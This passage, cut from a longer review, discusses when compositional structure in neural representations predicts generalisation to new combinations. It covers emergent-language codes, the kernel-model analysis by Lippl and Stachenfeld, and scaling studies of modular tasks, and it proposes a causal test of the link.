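| Give their difference and sum | 6% | 97% |
| Give other wrapped-around sums of the two | 0% | 0% |

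Whether a code helps depends on how much work the listener has to do to get from the code to the answer. A structure score that is computed without reference to the task can't measure this.

In a second experiment, the listener had to locate points in a disc. The speaker sent either each point's two coordinates or its coordinates on axes rotated by 45 degrees. Both codes required the same amount of work from the listener, because undoing the rotation only changes the matrix in its final, linear layer. Listeners learned both codes about equally fast and did about equally well on new points, even though each letter of the rotated code mixed the two original coordinates.

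The low-scoring codes that Chaabouni and colleagues found may work in a similar way. A pure lookup code has no suitable message for a new combination, so codes with 98% accuracy on new combinations probably have some regular structure that the scores can't detect.

### Harder new combinations

In a random split of a grid with 100 values per attribute, each value appears in training with about 90 partners. Auersperger and Pecina (2022), in *Defending Compositionality in Emergent Languages*, argued that this makes the test too easy. They included the value 0 in only three training pairs, (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0), and then tested the networks on the other 196 pairs containing 0.

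The networks that Chaabouni and colleagues had used got 91% of ordinary held-out pairs right but almost none of the harder ones. Networks with a modified attention mechanism averaged 42% on the harder pairs, with large differences between runs. Runs succeeded only if their codes had high positional disentanglement or topographic similarity, but some runs that scored high on these measures still failed. Auersperger and Pecina concluded that compositional structure is necessary but not sufficient.

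The evidence that structure isn't sufficient is strong. The original listener averaged only 44% on the harder pairs when given a hand-written compositional code. The evidence that structure is necessary is weaker, because all the successful runs used the modified networks, whose codes nearly always scored high. The modification could have caused both the high scores and the success. Bag-of-symbols disentanglement, however, was lower in the modified networks, averaging 0.11 compared with 0.67 in the original ones.

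*On the Correspondence between Compositionality and Imitation in Emergent Neural Communication* (2023) reports that topographic similarity had a rank correlation above 0.75 with generalisation, higher than that of validation accuracy. The networks' general competence can't explain all of this correlation, since topographic similarity and validation accuracy correlated at only 0.57. Adjusting for validation accuracy would still leave a correlation of about 0.6 between topographic similarity and generalisation.

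### What a linear readout can do with a new combination

*When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?* (Lippl and Stachenfeld, 2024) explains mathematically why a good representation may not be enough for success on new combinations. It studies kernel models, which keep the representation fixed and train only a linear readout. Their predictions depend only on how similar the inputs' representations are, as measured by dot products. Very wide networks can behave the same way, because training barely changes their internal representations.

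Their theory covers representations in which the similarity of two inputs depends only on how many parts they share. The model's output is then a sum of values, one for each part and each combination of parts that occurred in training. After training on blue squares, for example, the output for a blue square is

value(blue) + value(square) + value(blue square).

The last term lets the model memorise any answer for combinations seen in training. For a new combination of two parts, the model can only add the values of the parts. If blue circles never appeared in training, for example, the output for a blue circle is value(blue) + value(circle).

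This puts some tasks out of reach. Suppose items A and B belong to one group and D and E to another, and the model must give a positive score to pairs from the same group and a negative score to other pairs. If it can only add, then

score(A, B) + score(D, E) = score(A, E) + score(D, B).

The left side should be positive and the right side negative, so the model can't get all four pairs right if they are all new.

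### The blue circle again

The model can also do badly on tasks that addition can solve. The smallest example is the four-picture grid, with a readout that must give +1 for red and −1 for blue. It trains on the red square, red circle and blue square, and the blue circle is new.

We scale the similarities so that each picture has a similarity of 1 with itself, k with a picture that shares one part, and 0 with a picture that shares none. k is ½ in the shared-part code and 0 in the lookup code. If we join the two codes end to end, giving each picture eight units, k is ⅓.

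The output for any picture is the sum of its similarities to the three training pictures, each multiplied by a coefficient. Call the coefficients a for the red square, b for the red circle and c for the blue square. To fit the training answers exactly, they must satisfy

a + kb + kc = 1
ka + b = 1
ka + c = −1.

This gives a = 1/(1 − 2k²). The output for the blue circle is k(b + c) = −2k²/(1 − 2k²). The correct answer is −1, which the shared-part code gives exactly. The lookup code gives 0, and the joined code gives −2/7, or about −0.29.

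The separate values explain what goes wrong in the joined code:

| Value | Blue square (in training) | Blue circle (new) |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | −10/21 | −10/21 |
| Shape | −1/21 | +4/21 |
| Combination | −10/21 | none |
| Total | −1 | −6/21 |

Almost half the answer for the blue square comes from the memorised combination, which doesn't help with the blue circle. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this a memorisation leak. The model also associates circles with red, because the only circle in training was red. They call this a shortcut bias.

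The joined code would score well on a structure test. The additive model explains 86% of its variance, and a colour probe trained on all four pictures always identifies the colour correctly. The output for the blue circle is still on the correct side of zero, but a little noise could change the answer.

### Biased training data

The same effects appear in larger tasks. In one, each part stands for a number from −4 to 4, and the model must add two of them. If training includes only pairs that contain a 0, and k is 0.4, the output for every new pair is two thirds of the right answer. For 3 + 4, the model gives about 4.7. In general, if training pairs p of the numbers with all the others, and these p numbers average zero, the output is the right answer multiplied by

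pk / (1 + (p − 2)k).

With k still at 0.4, this factor rises to 0.8 for p = 2 and 0.89 for p = 4. Broader training data therefore improves generalisation even if the representation stays the same.

A shortcut can make a model do worse than chance. In another task, a context cue determines which of two features decides the category. Each feature has six values, three for each category. The hardest version leaves out of training every case where the first feature indicates category 2 and the second indicates category 1. In the remaining data, category 1 is correct two thirds of the time when the first feature matters, and category 2 is correct two thirds of the time when the second feature matters. A model can therefore get two thirds of the training data right from the context alone, but this shortcut gives the wrong answer on every case left out.

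Lippl and Stachenfeld found the same problems in convolutional networks, residual networks and vision transformers trained on inputs with a separate image for each part. The networks underestimated sums by a roughly constant factor and did worse than chance on the hardest version of the context task. But the theory did not predict the exact size of the errors, partly because training changed the networks' representations. On dSprites, Lippl and Stachenfeld also examined 1,800 networks trained to represent factors such as position separately. How strongly these networks represented single parts did not predict their errors on new sums.

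Changing the representation can also help. Kernel models can't solve the same-group task, but small networks that learned new features solved it because they learned identical weights for items in the same group.

### Scale and coverage

Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, tested whether ordinary networks learn to combine parts if they are large enough and have enough data. Each task combined a few modules from a larger set. A module was a matrix of weights, and adding up the chosen matrices produced a small network. The tested network received an input and a description of the task, and had to give the same output as the small network would for that input.

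Generalisation improved as the number of possible tasks grew, even when the researchers held out the same fraction of them. The number of training tasks needed for good generalisation grew more slowly than the number of possible tasks. Larger networks also generalised better, although they had more room to memorise. Redhardt and colleagues proved that a network can approximate all the tasks with a number of neurons that grows only in proportion to the number of modules, but the proof doesn't guarantee that training will produce such a network.

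Scaling up didn't fix poor generalisation when some modules never appeared in training, or when the modules formed separate groups that never mixed. Generalisation also suffered when some modules appeared very rarely, but not when a few appeared very often.

To look for structure, the researchers trained a linear decoder to read the task's modules from the network's third hidden layer, and scored it on held-out tasks. They also tried to decode the modules directly from the task descriptions. These are the results for four ways of describing a task, with 16 modules and up to three per task:

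| Task description | Decoding from the description (R²) | Decoding from the third layer (R²) | Generalisation (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of modules | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Sentence | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| List scrambled by a fixed network | 0.56 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Examples of inputs and outputs | −0.23 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

In the last two rows, the network had to produce the linear structure itself, because the hidden layer can't simply have inherited it from the description. Conversely, networks that failed to generalise could lose the structure even when they received a plain list of modules.

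Redhardt and colleagues also proved that if a network succeeds on nearly all tasks, and the tasks differ enough, some decoder can identify the task from its description. That decoder may be arbitrarily complicated, so the theorem doesn't explain why a linear one worked. Uselis and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the input to the last layer must have linear structure. Their theorem doesn't apply to earlier layers, so a network can still receive an entangled code and untangle it in its middle layers.

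### Why scores and generalisation correlate

In the experiments by Redhardt and colleagues, decoding scores explained 94–100% of the variance in generalisation across different held-out fractions and 84–93% across different model sizes.

One possible reason is that the score already includes a test of generalisation. A decoder scored on held-out tasks has to work on new combinations, just as the network does, so both will fail if the network processes those combinations in an unfamiliar way. Cross-condition generalisation performance has the same problem, because it is the accuracy of a classifier on new combinations. Such scores can help to explain a failure, but they don't predict it independently. An independent prediction requires a score calculated from the training combinations alone, which is what Chaabouni and colleagues used.

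The training data could also cause both the structure and the success. Redhardt and colleagues obtained their highest correlations by varying how many tasks they held out, which changes many aspects of what the network learns. Controlled experiments in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, an earlier paper by Uselis et al. (2025), showed that covering more combinations led image networks to develop additive structure and to generalise, while simply adding more data wasn't enough.

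Suppose networks trained on narrow data have structure scores around 0.3 and get 40% of new combinations right, while those trained on broad data have scores around 0.8 and get 95% right. The overall correlation will be close to 1 even if the scores predict nothing among networks trained on the same data. Comparing runs that differ only in their random starting weights avoids this problem. Andreas and Chaabouni et al. made such comparisons and found much weaker relationships.

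Differences in difficulty can also make measured structure predict success. Redhardt and colleagues gave four image generators 27 kinds of prompt, such as "A panda with melon as eyes wearing a Hawaiian shirt". The generators did better on the kinds of prompt whose parts were easier to decode from the generators' activations, and decoding scores explained 49–76% of the variance in success. But the same kinds of prompt tended to be hard for all four generators, so some concepts may be harder both to decode and to draw.

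Finally, structure may cause generalisation. Testing this requires changing only the structure. Kharitonov and Baroni did so with their hand-written codes, and accuracy on naming the attributes fell from 97% to about 9% when they switched to the rotated code. This is good evidence of a causal effect, but the effect reversed when they changed the task. Lippl and Stachenfeld came close to such a test in convolutional networks by moving the two digits in each image further apart. This made the representation depend less on particular combinations and improved accuracy on the sums of new pairs, without consistently changing performance on familiar ones.

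For networks that learn their own representations, researchers could train several copies on the same data and penalise non-additive activations in half of them. They would apply the penalty only to the training combinations and train all the copies to the same accuracy. If the penalised copies then did better on new combinations, neither the training data nor a hidden generalisation test could explain the difference.
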